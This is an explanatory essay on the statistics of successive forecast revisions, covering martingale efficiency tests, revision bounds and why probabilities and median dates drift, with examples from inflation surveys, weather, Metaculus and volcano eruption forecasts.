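# What Successive Forecast Revisions Reveal: Economics, Weather and AI Timelines

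## What is a forecast revision, and what can cause one?

A forecast revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same event, the later minus the earlier. Consensus Economics polls professional forecasters every month, producing 24 forecasts of each year's economic growth, the first in January of the year before and the last in December of the year itself. Weather services update their forecast for a given day at least once a day as it approaches. People who forecast when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability publish a date and replace it some months later. A revision can reflect a change in the outlook or how well the forecaster kept up with the facts, and it is often hard to tell which.

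### One number, forecast four times

Suppose an economist forecasts in January that consumer prices will rise by 2.0 per cent over the next calendar year. She raises her forecast to 2.4 per cent in April, 2.5 per cent in July and 2.9 per cent in October. Prices in fact rise by 3.0 per cent.

| Month of forecast | Forecast | Revision | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 2.0 | – | +1.0 |
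| April | 2.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| July | 2.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| October | 2.9 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The last column is the forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips the sign of their results.)

Each forecast has an information set, which is everything the forecaster could have used at the time. For the April forecast, that includes published prices and wages, the cost of oil, and her own January forecast. A wage figure that came out in March belongs to the April information set whether or not she looked at it.

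All four forecasts concern the same year's inflation, which makes them fixed-event forecasts. Rolling-event forecasts always look the same distance ahead, so the event changes, as in a quarterly survey of expected inflation over the next twelve months. Yetman (2018), in *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, explains that fixed events are better for studying revisions because the outcome being forecast stays the same, so a change in the forecast has to come from a changed expectation. A rolling forecast can rise simply because the twelve-month window has dropped a month of low inflation and added one of high inflation.

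Researchers who lack rolling twelve-month forecasts often approximate them by blending the forecasts for this year and next. In October, the blend takes three twelfths of this year's forecast and nine twelfths of next year's. Yetman checked the method on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey that collects both calendar-year and twelve-month forecasts. The blend differed from the actual twelve-month forecast by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on average, about a tenth of the inflation rate. The blend can also change when a forecaster has revised nothing. If she forecasts 2.0 percent for this year and 3.0 percent for next, and keeps both forecasts unchanged from January to October, the blended figure rises from 2.0 to 2.75 percent.

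### Why errors and revisions are tied together

To get from the economist's January forecast to her October forecast, add up the revisions in between: 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 2.9. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, write this step out for any number of forecasts, and subtracting both sides from the outcome gives the result that matters here. Call the forecasts $F_1, \dots, F_n$ and the outcome $Y$. Write $r_j = F_j - F_{j-1}$ for a revision and $e_i = Y - F_i$ for an error. Then

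$$e_i = r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + \dots + r_n + e_n.$$

The error of any forecast equals the sum of all later revisions plus the error of the last forecast. January's error of 1.0 is the sum of three revisions (0.4, 0.1 and 0.4) and October's error of 0.1. April's error of 0.6 is the sum of the last two revisions (0.1 and 0.4) and October's error, and July's error of 0.5 is the sum of the last revision (0.4) and October's error.

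This is simple arithmetic, and it would hold even if the economist had picked her forecasts at random. It is useful because it turns a question about errors into a question about revisions. If somebody in April could have known that the July and October revisions would both be upward, they would have had good reason to think the April forecast too low. The economist William Nordhaus made this point in 1987, in a remark quoted in *How quickly do forecasters incorporate news?* (Isiklar, Lahiri and Loungani, 2006). He said that anyone who can reliably say your next forecast will be 2 per cent lower can improve the one you have just made. This reasoning ultimately leads to the martingale property, under which the expected next forecast equals the present one.

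The identity also shows that errors depend on the outcome, while revisions don't. Statistical offices often change their published figures, so it can be unclear which version a forecaster was trying to predict. If the office later raises the 3.0 to 3.2, every error in the table increases by 0.2 and every revision stays the same. Isiklar and colleagues count this as an advantage of studying revisions alone. But Patton and Timmermann point out that a method that doesn't use the outcome checks only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. Properly constructed forecasts of an invented series, unrelated to the real one, could pass.

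### Five ways to get from 2.4 to 2.5

Take the smallest revision in the table, the 0.1 that the economist added in July. At least five different stories would produce it.

**New facts.** Wages may have risen half a point faster than she expected, and she may count a fifth of any such surprise towards inflation, which would raise her forecast by 0.1 points. Some forecasters publish this arithmetic. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs a "nowcast", a model's running estimate of economic growth in a quarter before the official figure exists. Its *Nowcasting Report* (2018) for 21 December shows that the model had predicted growth of 0.158 per cent in November's consumer spending, and the published figure was 0.326. The difference, multiplied by a weight of 0.215, raised the nowcast by 0.036 points. New data change the nowcast only to the extent that they differ from the model's prediction.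 In the *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for 5 April, the unemployment rate was almost exactly as predicted and moved the nowcast by less than a thousandth of a point.

A correction to a past month's figure counts as a new fact, even though it concerns old events, because nobody could have used it before it existed. Such corrections added 0.064 points to the April 2019 nowcast, more than many individual releases do. The exception is when the statistical office's corrections follow a pattern that forecasters could have learned.

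**Old facts, used late.** By April the economist may already have seen enough to justify 2.5. She went only as far as 2.4, and July's revision is the remainder. Isiklar and colleagues describe the general pattern with a simple example, in which forecasters use part of each month's news at once, some a month later and the rest a month after that:

$$r_t = \varepsilon_t + m_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + m_2\varepsilon_{t-2}.$$

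Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the effect of this month's news on this month's revision, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set how much older news comes through with a delay. This month's news accounts for $1/(1 + m_1^2 + m_2^2)$ of the variance of the revisions, or about 76 per cent when $m_1 = 0.5$ and $m_2 = 0.25$. Delayed news can also enter forecasts in jumps. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) models forecasters who face a fixed penalty every time they revise. They leave their forecast unchanged while small pieces of news accumulate, then make one large revision.

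**A changed method or definition** can cause a revision. She may have re-estimated her model, or switched to a price index that includes housing costs, so the same facts now give 2.5. In April 2019, the New York Fed listed the effect of re-estimated parameters, 0.004 points, on its own line. *The nowcast revision analysis extended* (Hayashi and Tachi, 2021) gives a way to break that effect down by variable.

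It can be hard to tell whether a revision comes from a change of method or from news. When the New York Fed later reconstructed its nowcast for the second quarter of 2020, it found that the first sign of recession came on 1 April, when new parameter estimates added a factor for COVID-19. That is formally a change of method, but the bank made it only because of the pandemic, and it built the current form of the model afterwards.

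A consensus forecast, the mean of several people's predictions, can change because different people respond. Suppose that in April five forecasters predict inflation of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 percent, for a mean of 2.4. In July the forecaster who predicted 2.0 doesn't reply, the other four repeat their numbers, and the mean rises to 2.5. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, document changes of membership in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and warn against interpreting changes in its averages as changes in anyone's expectations. They recommend following individual forecasters or, failing that, a group whose membership stays fixed.

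**Random error.** Forecasters usually report inflation to one decimal place, so a change from 2.44 to 2.46 appears as a change from 2.4 to 2.5. They also make mistakes. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks each forecaster for both quarterly and annual inflation forecasts, and in some quarters the two sets of answers cover the same period and should agree. Yetman found average gaps of less than 0.1 points, but the gap exceeded 0.4 points in 4.5 per cent of cases and 1 point in 1.4 per cent. An error of 0.1 points is therefore unsurprising, and noise alone could occasionally produce a revision as large as any in the table.

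### What a collection of series can separate

All five explanations fit the July revision, which is a single number, and learning the outcome doesn't help much in choosing between them. Three upward revisions and a last forecast that was still too low could mean that the forecaster adjusted too slowly, but three revisions would share a direction one time in four even if upward and downward revisions were equally likely and independent of each other.

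With many series the causes start to leave different traces. Tian and Goodwin (2018), in *An Unobserved Component Modeling Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts*, work this out for forecasts of Melbourne's daily maximum temperature, revised each day from up to 14 days ahead. They treat a forecast as the outcome, minus the news that has yet to arrive, plus noise unrelated to the outcome, plus a bias common to all forecasts made at that distance. A revision is then the news that arrived in between, plus the change in the noise, plus the change in the bias. Over many days these parts behave differently:

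- News that has yet to arrive is correlated with the outcome but not with the forecast, since the forecaster couldn't have included it. The error it causes can only shrink, on average, as the day comes closer.
- Noise is correlated with the forecast and not with the outcome, and it may grow or shrink from one day to the next.
- Bias is what remains after averaging the errors at a given distance, because the other two average to zero.

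Late use of old facts is harder to detect this way. If a forecaster took in every fact exactly one day late, their forecasts would look the same as those of a punctual forecaster whose facts arrived a day later. Telling the two apart requires knowing when the facts became available.

Each series is usually short, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposes pooling forecasts of several events to get a more powerful test. But pooled series are rarely independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent series would. Isiklar and colleagues, who study growth forecasts for 18 countries, note that a shock in one country moves forecasts for its trading partners, and that news in a given month tends to shift the forecasts for the current year and the next year together.

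A run of surprises can also make forecasters look slow to use information. Growth in the 1990s surprised forecasters, and if it kept exceeding their expectations, even a prompt forecaster would have revised upward repeatedly. Isiklar and colleagues propose checking for runs of downward revisions, because late use of information should produce runs in both directions, whereas surprises of that sort should produce mainly upward ones. Even then, the pattern may not identify the cause. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (2013) treats published forecasts as a mixture of a model's output and an expert's intuition, and shows that the correlation between successive revisions depends on how the intuition behaves and how it relates to the news. On that account, the sign of the correlation is not enough to establish whether forecasters reacted slowly or overreacted.

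### The world and the forecaster

The October forecast's rise from 2.5 to 2.9 may or may not mean that the outlook for inflation worsened over the summer. If wages and energy prices came in higher than expected during those months, the outlook did worsen then. If the economist was catching up on what she could have known in spring, the outlook worsened in spring, and the October revision is evidence about her habits. If the panel changed, the revision may not be evidence of a worse outlook or of her habits.

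In all of these cases, the new forecast can be the best number available, even if the correction came late. But it is a mistake to treat the date and size of the revision as the date and size of a change in prices.

Anchoring is one habit that could open such a gap. In general terms it means staying too close to a reference value, such as one's own previous forecast or the last published figure. A simple version makes the new forecast a weighted average:

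$$F_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,F^{*} + a\,R,$$

where $F^{*}$ is the forecast that the information warrants, $R$ is the reference value and $a$ is the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1. "Too close" means too close given the information. A forecast that hardly moves in a month without news shows no anchoring at all. Economists also use the word in a second sense, which carries no criticism: Yetman calls long-range inflation forecasts "anchored" when they sit near some long-run level and respond little to current inflation.

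Suppose that $a$ is 0.2, the reference is the previous published forecast, and only two pieces of news arrive all year. The first arrives before April and justifies raising the forecast from 2.0 to 2.5. The second arrives between the July and October forecasts and justifies raising it to 3.0. The anchored forecaster publishes 2.4 in April, 2.48 (rounded to 2.5) in July and 2.9 in October, which matches the table. An unanchored forecaster would publish the same figures after receiving three separate pieces of news that justified increases of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The mean forecast of a large panel would also match, after rounding, if a random four fifths of its members updated fully each time and the rest repeated their last answer, even though no member was anchored.

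## What would revisions look like if each forecast used all the information available?

An economist who raises her inflation forecast from 2.4 to 2.5 percent has revised too little only if the facts warranted a larger change. We can judge that by comparing her forecasts with the ones she would have published if she had used all the available information each time. We can say quite a lot about those forecasts without knowing what the facts were, because nobody should be able to predict the direction of their revisions.

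### Why the next revision should average zero

A forecaster bases each forecast $F_i$ of an outcome $Y$ on an information set $I_i$. If she wants to minimize her expected squared error, her best forecast is the mean of $Y$ given that information, because adding any amount $c$ to that mean would raise her expected squared error by $c^2$. So $F_i = E[Y \mid I_i]$.

Suppose also that the forecaster forgets nothing, so each information set contains the one before it. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) consider this a reasonable requirement in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, since forecasters usually still have the data they used earlier.

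Now imagine that in April she is waiting for a wage report. A strong report would take her forecast to 3.0 and a weak one to 2.0, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her April forecast has to be 2.5. If she publishes 2.2, she is publishing a number that she herself expects to raise. The general form of this argument is the law of iterated expectations:

$$E[F_{i+1} \mid I_i] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid I_{i+1}] \,\big|\, I_i\big] = E[Y \mid I_i] = F_i.$$

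The expected next forecast equals the current one, $F_i$, so the series is a martingale. Subtracting $F_i$ from both sides gives $E[r_{i+1} \mid I_i] = 0$, where $r_{i+1}$ is the next revision and $I_i$ is the information available now. Revisions therefore have mean zero.

The other properties take one more line. Let $X$ be any number that the forecaster already knew when she made forecast $i$. Then

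$$E[X\,r_{i+1}] = E\big[X\,E[r_{i+1} \mid I_i]\big] = 0,$$

and since the revision has mean zero, its covariance with $X$ is zero too. $X$ can be any earlier forecast, so revisions are uncorrelated with earlier forecasts. It can be any earlier revision, so revisions are uncorrelated with one another. The same argument works for the error $e_i$, which is uncorrelated with everything in $I_i$.

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) write in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* that efficient forecasts, plotted on a chart, approach the outcome along a spiky path. A smooth path is suspicious because each step helps to predict the next. This is true however the forecaster works, and *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) points out that the numbers can come from a neural network or a rough spreadsheet.

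### Weak and strong efficiency

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. An outsider can rarely list all that information, so he tests a weaker requirement, weak efficiency, which counts only the past forecasts as information. It comes down to two testable propositions:

- Forecast errors are uncorrelated with past revisions.
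- Forecast revisions are uncorrelated with past revisions.

In the working-paper version of *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1985) relates the idea to efficiency in financial markets. Successive revisions in his data were nearly always positively correlated.

The rule about revisions follows from the rule about errors. A revision is the difference between two successive errors, $r_{i+1} = e_i - e_{i+1}$, and if neither error is correlated with past revisions, their difference can't be either. But the rule about revisions is easier to test. In an example from Bakhshi and colleagues, a monthly survey asks for inflation over the next twelve months. Two successive forecasts cover eleven of the same months, so a single shock can make both wrong, and their errors are correlated even if every forecaster is rational. Efficient revisions to a fixed-event forecast aren't correlated in this way,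 because each reflects only the news that arrived since the last one.

As Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) explain in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, strong efficiency also requires the forecast error to be uncorrelated with other variables known at the time. Suppose an economist follows wages closely but never looks at the price of oil. If she uses the wage data well, her forecasts form a martingale and pass both of Nordhaus's tests. But after oil prices rise, her forecasts will be too low on average, and anyone who knew about the rise could improve them. Wilkinson and Ferro show that forecasts can form a martingale even when the forecaster ignores some of the available information, provided that each forecast uses at least the information that went into the earlier ones. Passing the weak tests therefore shows that she made good use of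 her own past forecasts, but not how much of the other available information she used.

Nordhaus joked, in a passage that Clements and colleagues quote, that a baboon could produce weakly efficient forecasts by wiring himself to a random-number generator. The baboon would pass the test on revisions, because his are random, but fail the test on errors. Each random upward revision raises his forecast without changing the outcome, so his errors are negatively correlated with his past revisions.

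### Four pieces of news

Suppose that inflation next year will be 2.0 per cent plus the effects of four independent pieces of news, each of which is equally likely to add or subtract half a percentage point. An efficient forecaster publishes one forecast before any news and another after each piece. The table below shows the variances of her forecasts and errors over many such years. The last column shows one year in which the news was up, up, down, up.

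| Pieces of news so far | Variance of forecast | Variance of error | Root mean squared error | Forecast in one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Of the sixteen equally likely sequences of news, four begin with two rises. Two of those four continue with a rise and two with a fall, so after two upward revisions, the third is equally likely to be up or down.

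The two variance columns always add up to 1.00, the variance of inflation itself. This holds for any efficient forecast. The outcome is the forecast plus the error, and the two are uncorrelated, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(F_i) + \operatorname{Var}(e_i).$$

The later revisions and the last forecast's error, which together make up $e_i$, are uncorrelated with one another in an efficient series, so their variances add:

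$$\operatorname{Var}(e_i) = \operatorname{Var}(r_{i+1}) + \dots + \operatorname{Var}(r_n) + \operatorname{Var}(e_n).$$

Each revision would increase the variance of the forecast, and reduce the variance of the error, by an amount equal to the revision's own variance. So as the event nears, forecasts should vary more from year to year and errors should vary less.

Good forecasts should vary more as the date they predict gets closer, because a forecaster who knows little about a distant year has little reason to depart from the long-run average. Patton and Timmermann use a simple model of quarterly American inflation in which half of any departure from the average carries over to the next quarter. In that model, the variance of the best forecast one quarter ahead is 25 per cent of the variance of inflation. The share falls to about 6 per cent two quarters ahead and 0.4 per cent four quarters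 ahead, where the best forecast is almost a constant.

A slow forecaster who receives the same four pieces of news puts half of each into her forecast at once and the other half into the next one. Her second and third revisions each contain half of the second piece of news, and the correlation between them is 0.5. After two pieces of news, her forecast has a variance of 0.3125 and her error a variance of 0.5625. These add up to 0.875, which is 0.125 less than the outcome's variance of 1. The difference is twice the covariance between her forecast and her error, which would be zero if she were efficient.

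### Bounds that can be tested across horizons

Patton and Timmermann turn these results into inequalities that researchers can check on real forecasts. For an efficient forecaster, as the event nears:

- The mean squared error must not rise.
- The variance of the forecasts must not fall.
- The covariance between forecast and outcome must not fall, since it equals the variance of the forecast.

There are also limits on the revisions. A revision that covers a longer span must have a mean square at least as large as one that covers only the end of that span. And the variance of a revision can be at most twice its covariance with the outcome:

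$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \le 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, r).$$

The factor of two comes from the effect of a revision on the mean squared error. If a revision is uncorrelated with the forecast it replaces, it changes the mean squared error by $\operatorname{Var}(r) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, r)$. The bound requires that revising not make the forecast worse on average. For an efficient revision, the variance equals the covariance, so it is half the maximum the bound allows. The bound fails only when the noise in a revision has more variance than the news.

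To test a bound such as the one on squared errors, researchers estimate the difference between each pair of neighbouring horizons and check whether the differences, taken together, have the wrong sign by more than chance would explain. American growth became much steadier around 1984, so a one-year-ahead forecast made in 1982 could easily have had larger expected errors than a three-year-ahead forecast of growth in 1985, even if both used all the information available. Comparing forecasts of the same years avoids this problem because the calmer years then reduce errors at every horizon.

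The bounds differ greatly in what they can detect. In simulations with 100 observations, Patton and Timmermann added the same amount of noise to forecasts at every horizon. The bound on squared errors had little power to detect it, because equal noise raises all the errors and leaves their order unchanged. The bound on the variance of revisions detected the noise in roughly 70 to 99 per cent of the simulations. *A State Space Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts* (Goodwin and Tian, 2017) gives the conditions under which noisy forecasts satisfy every bound, so satisfying them all is only limited evidence that forecasts use all the information available.

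The slow forecaster also satisfies the bounds. Her forecast variance rises, her error variance falls, and each of her revisions improves the forecast on average. The correlation between her revisions shows that her forecasts are inefficient, but none of the bounds measures it. Patton and Timmermann prove more generally that the bounds and the standard regression of outcomes on forecasts each detect failures that the other misses. They also propose regressing the outcome on the earliest forecast and every later revision together. If the forecasts are efficient, each coefficient should be one and the intercept zero.

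For the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve's own forecasts, the combined tests rejected efficiency for output growth and for two measures of inflation. The data covered 79 quarters between 1981 and 2000, at horizons from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. The clearest violation was in the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, where the forecasts varied more at long horizons than at short ones. I would put more weight on the overall result than on any single bound, because several of the deflator's rejections vanished in a sample extended to 89 quarters.

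### What the benchmark takes for granted

A forecaster can fail these tests without having neglected any facts, because the derivation relied on several assumptions, including that she forgets nothing. Patton and Timmermann describe a series in which each value depends mostly on the value two periods earlier. A forecast based on that older value has an error variance only 28 per cent as large as the variance of the series. If the forecaster then replaces the older value with the newest one, her forecast gets much worse, and its error variance rises to 75 per cent of the series variance.

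The definition of the event also has to stay fixed. Bakhshi and colleagues study a Merrill Lynch survey of fund managers whose question changed in 1998 from one British price index (RPI) to another (RPIX). Central banks raise a similar problem because they often assume a particular path for interest rates when they forecast. Their forecasts may therefore differ from the outcomes they expect, in which case the standard tests can reject efficiency too often or too rarely.

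The forecast must also be a mean. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that inflation will be 2 per cent and a 30 per cent chance that it will be 5 per cent. The mean is 2.9 per cent. A forecaster who reports the most likely value says 2 per cent, and on average she will have to revise it up by 0.9 percentage points once the truth is known. Medians can drift for a similar reason, which matters for forecasts of dates.

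Forecasts of uncertainty aren't martingales either. In the four-news example, the forecaster's variance for the outcome falls predictably from 1.00 to 0.75 to 0.50. Clements and colleagues found that Manzan had applied the test for means to variance forecasts from American and European surveys, and had concluded that professional forecasters were revising irrationally. Clements and colleagues instead used a version of the Patton–Timmermann bounds to test whether the variances declined as the event approached, and the forecasts overwhelmingly passed.

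### When one kind of error costs more

The remaining assumption is squared-error loss, under which being a point too low is exactly as bad as being a point too high. (A somewhat wider family of loss functions, known as Bregman losses, also makes the mean the best forecast.) Many forecasters don't face costs like that. A city treasurer who budgets for pay rises linked to inflation may find a shortfall far more painful than a surplus. One convenient way to write such a loss is

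$$L(e) = \exp(ae) - ae - 1, \qquad a > 0,$$

which grows much faster when the outcome exceeds the forecast. If the outcome, given her information, has a normal distribution with mean $m_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the forecast that minimises her expected loss is

$$F_i = m_i + \tfrac{a}{2}\sigma_i^2.$$

She adds a safety margin in proportion to her uncertainty. As the event nears, the uncertainty shrinks and the margin shrinks with it, so her revisions have a negative mean:

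$$E[r_{i+1} \mid I_i] = \tfrac{a}{2}\big(E[\sigma_{i+1}^2 \mid I_i] - \sigma_i^2\big).$$

If $a = 1$ and there are four pieces of normally distributed news, each with a variance of 0.25, the treasurer starts at 2.5 when the mean is 2.0 and lowers her forecast by an average of 0.125 each time. This average decline is predictable even though she uses her information perfectly. Her revisions are still uncorrelated because the margin shrinks by the same amount every year, so she would pass a test that allows for a non-zero average revision.

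Clements's 1997 paper on fixed-event forecasts considers asymmetric loss together with error variances that change over time, a combination that can also make successive revisions correlated. Suppose that half of all years are calm, with a variance of 0.2 for each piece of news, and half are turbulent, with a variance of 2.0, and that the treasurer knows from the start which kind of year it is. She lowers her margin by 0.1 at each revision in a calm year and by 1.0 in a turbulent one. A researcher who pools the years will find that large downward revisions tend to follow large downward revisions, with a correlation of about 0.16. This correlation could be mistaken for slow use of information, even though the treasurer used every fact as soon as it arrived.

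Timmermann and Patton show in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts* that all the standard properties can fail when the forecaster's loss is asymmetric and the process is non-linear. So rejecting weak efficiency means rejecting the joint hypothesis that the forecaster used her information well and was trying to report a mean.

### Unpredictable revisions can still be large

The martingale benchmark requires the next revision to average zero given what the forecaster knows, but its likely size can depend on the date, the distance to the event, or how turbulent things have been. People often describe a martingale as a random walk, but that suggests steps of similar size, which the benchmark doesn't require.

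*Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* models each revision of an efficient forecast as the latest news multiplied by a weight that depends on how far away the event is. In the inflation model above, a one-point surprise moves the forecast for the next quarter by half a point and the forecast for the quarter after that by a quarter of a point. A surprise of a given size therefore produces a larger revision when the event is closer.

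In weather forecasting, the most informative revision can come several days before the event. Goodwin and Tian estimate that the revision containing the most new information about Melbourne's maximum temperature came six days ahead, and seven days ahead after an American weather model was upgraded in May 2012. A farmer could therefore know on which day the forecast was likely to change most, but not whether it would become warmer or cooler.

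Efficient revisions carry information about the outcome, even though the forecaster cannot predict their direction in advance. The covariance of an efficient revision with the outcome equals the revision's own variance, so the outcome is on average one point higher for every point of upward revision. If an oil embargo justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2 to 4 per cent, an efficient forecaster raises it to 4 at once. A forecaster who raises it to 3 now and to 4 next month will look steadier, but the published forecast will be a point too low for a month.

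## How far, and in which direction, should a probability or an expected date move?

A sound probability can be far more likely to fall tomorrow than to rise. The next revision can still average zero, as it should, because a small chance of a large rise can balance a large chance of a small fall. Forecasts of whether something will happen before a deadline often behave this way, and they can fall for weeks without anybody having made a mistake.

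### Ten quiet days

Suppose that an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening on any given day, and a forecaster publishes the probability that it will happen before a deadline ten days away. Ten quiet days in a row have a probability of $0.99^{10}$, or 90.44 per cent, so she starts at 9.56 per cent. If the first day is quiet, nine remain and her forecast falls to 8.65 per cent. If the event happens, it goes to 100. In percentage points, the expected change is zero, apart from rounding:

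$$0.99 \times (-0.9135) + 0.01 \times 90.44 \approx 0.$$

She is 99 per cent sure that tomorrow's forecast will be lower than today's, and about nine times in ten her forecast will fall every day until it reaches zero. She would still be wrong to lower it today, because if she published 8.65 per cent now, her forecasts would be about 0.9 points too low on average.

A probability can fall almost every day without offering traders a profit on average. The blogger Scott Alexander worried about a chart like this on Metaculus, a website that collects volunteers' forecasts and publishes a combined figure for each question. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post that examines his worry, quotes his argument that if a share fell for twenty days running, somebody would bet against the share around the tenth day, and that would end the decline. But a trader who bets against the ten-day event sells a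 ticket for 9.56 that pays 100 if the event happens, and buys it back the next day for 8.65. She gains 0.91 on ninety-nine days out of a hundred and loses 90.44 on the other, so on average she makes nothing.

Some share prices drift for the same reason. A reader of the post describes a company trading at \$100 when a buyer offers \$200 a share. The price jumps to about \$170 and then creeps up to \$200, unless the deal collapses and the price drops back to about \$100. If investors care only about the average payoff, a price of \$170 means they think the deal has a 70 per cent chance of completion. Another reader gives an example with much steeper drift, in which someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasts whether a zero will come up. The probability starts at 65 per cent and, if no zero appears, falls to 61, 57, 52, 47, 41, 34, 27, 19, 10 and finally 0. This unbroken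 decline happens about 35 per cent of the time.

Anyone who looks only at open questions sees only those where the event hasn't happened yet. In about 904 of 1,000 questions like the ten-day one, the probability slides to zero, and in the other 96 it jumps to 100%. The revisions average zero over all 1,000 questions, but over the 904 they average a fall of 0.96 points a day. A researcher who cuts off each series just before its question resolves leaves out the jumps, and will therefore find a bias that doesn't exist.

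A forecast can also tend to drift one way without a deadline. Suppose a candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, and a poll looks good for 70 per cent of eventual winners and 30 per cent of eventual losers. A good poll has a probability of 54 per cent and raises the forecast to 77.8 per cent. A bad one has a probability of 46 per cent and lowers it to 39.1 per cent. The average is still 60 per cent, but a rise is more likely than a fall because the forecaster already thinks the candidate will probably win, and most eventual winners get good polls. For a candidate at 90 per cent the asymmetry is greater, with a 66 per cent chance of gaining 5.5 points and a 34 per cent chance of losing 10.6. This poll produces equal and opposite moves only when the forecast starts at 50 per cent.

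So a forecaster doesn't show much skill just because the crowd keeps moving towards her view. Suppose the crowd gives each of twenty events an 80 per cent chance, and sixteen of them happen. If she gave all twenty a 95 per cent chance, the crowd will have moved towards her forecast sixteen times. But her mean squared error is 0.1825, worse than the crowd's 0.16, because she was so confident about the four events that didn't happen.

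### Crowd averages that really do lag

Alexander also suggested a more mundane explanation for the falling chart, that old predictions stay in the average. Suppose that at the start of a war people give an 80 per cent chance that one side will occupy the other's territory, and it soon becomes clear that the chance is nearer 10 per cent. With 100 original predictions and five new ones a day, the mean is 76.7 per cent after one day, 56.7 after ten and 45 after twenty, even though every new prediction is 10 per cent.

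This drift is a defect. In the ten-day example, a small chance of a jump to 100 compensated for the expected fall, but here nothing does. Anyone who knows how the website calculates its average can beat it by predicting 10.

A median lags differently from a mean. In the same example, it would stay at 80 until the twenty-first day, when the new predictions would outnumber the old ones, and then drop straight to 10. Metaculus publishes a median, and Alexander granted that its formula is somewhat better than his toy version but thought it didn't entirely remove the problem.

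*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checks the daily changes in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If old predictions were holding the median back, a rise on one day should tend to precede another rise. Instead, a rise was followed on average by a fall. The post attributes this to noise on questions with few forecasters, where one odd prediction moves the median and later ones move it back. The busiest questions did show some momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but it was gone by the second day. That estimate was read by eye from a chart, and the author doubts that it applies to any particular question. The Metaculus median therefore seems to lag slightly, but far too briefly to produce weeks of decline.

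A check like this has to use the probabilities themselves, because the log-odds of a sound forecast generally drift, as a reader of the post proves. Log-odds, which some forecasters prefer to work in, are the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the 60 per cent candidate above, they start at 0.41 and their expected value after the poll is 0.47.

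### Dates that recede

Forecasts of when something will happen can drift even more persistently. Suppose a volcano has a 10 per cent chance of erupting in any year, spread evenly through the year, however long it has been quiet. The median wait $m$ solves $0.9^m = 0.5$, which gives 6.6 years. If the volcano is still quiet a year later, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the median date has moved one year later.

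| Forecast made at the start of | Median date | Mean date | Chance of eruption before 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 2036.6 | 2039.5 | 65.1% |
| 2031, no eruption yet | 2037.6 | 2040.5 | 61.3% |
| 2032, no eruption yet | 2038.6 | 2041.5 | 57.0% |
| 2035, no eruption yet | 2041.6 | 2044.5 | 41.0% |

The mean date also moves one year later after each quiet year, but it is a martingale, meaning that its expected change is zero. There is a 0.9 probability that it moves one year later and a 0.1 probability that the volcano erupts, which brings it forward by nine years on average. The median isn't a martingale. An eruption brings it forward by only about 6.1 years, so its expected change is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 6.1$, or about 0.29 years. A flawless forecaster who reports medians should therefore expect to push her date back by about three and a half months a year, even with eruptions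 counted.

If she is unsure how active the volcano is, she learns from a quiet year, and the date moves back faster. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance of an eruption is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 5 per cent. Her median wait starts at about 6.0 years. A quiet year makes the lower figure more plausible and lengthens the remaining wait to 6.4 years, so the date moves back by more than 1.4 years. After five quiet years, it has moved back by seven and a half years in total.

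For other kinds of event, the expected date should hardly move. Suppose a bridge is due to open in ten years, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the date is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of three years. She thought it very unlikely to open in the first year, so its failure to do so shifts her median by only about two days. If her published date slips by a year in that time, something other than the passing of a year has moved it. A reader can't judge from the median alone whether a date has slipped too far, because it doesn't show how the forecaster spread her probability over the years.

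The last column of the table avoids the trouble with medians. The chance of an eruption before a fixed date is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 if the eruption comes in time and 0 if it doesn't, so it is a martingale. (The column's values match those of the ten-sided die.) Dean Foster and Robert Stine, in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, make the same conversion for any forecast that comes with a full distribution. They pick a threshold, such as 3 per cent for inflation, and follow the probability that the outcome will fall below it, a series they call a threshold martingale. Unlike dates or growth rates, probabilities also have a fixed scale, so it is possible to work out how much they should move in total.

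### The total amount of movement

Call the successive probabilities $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_T$, where the last one is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the revisions of a sound series are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is $p_0(1-p_0)$:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - p_{t-1})^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0).$$

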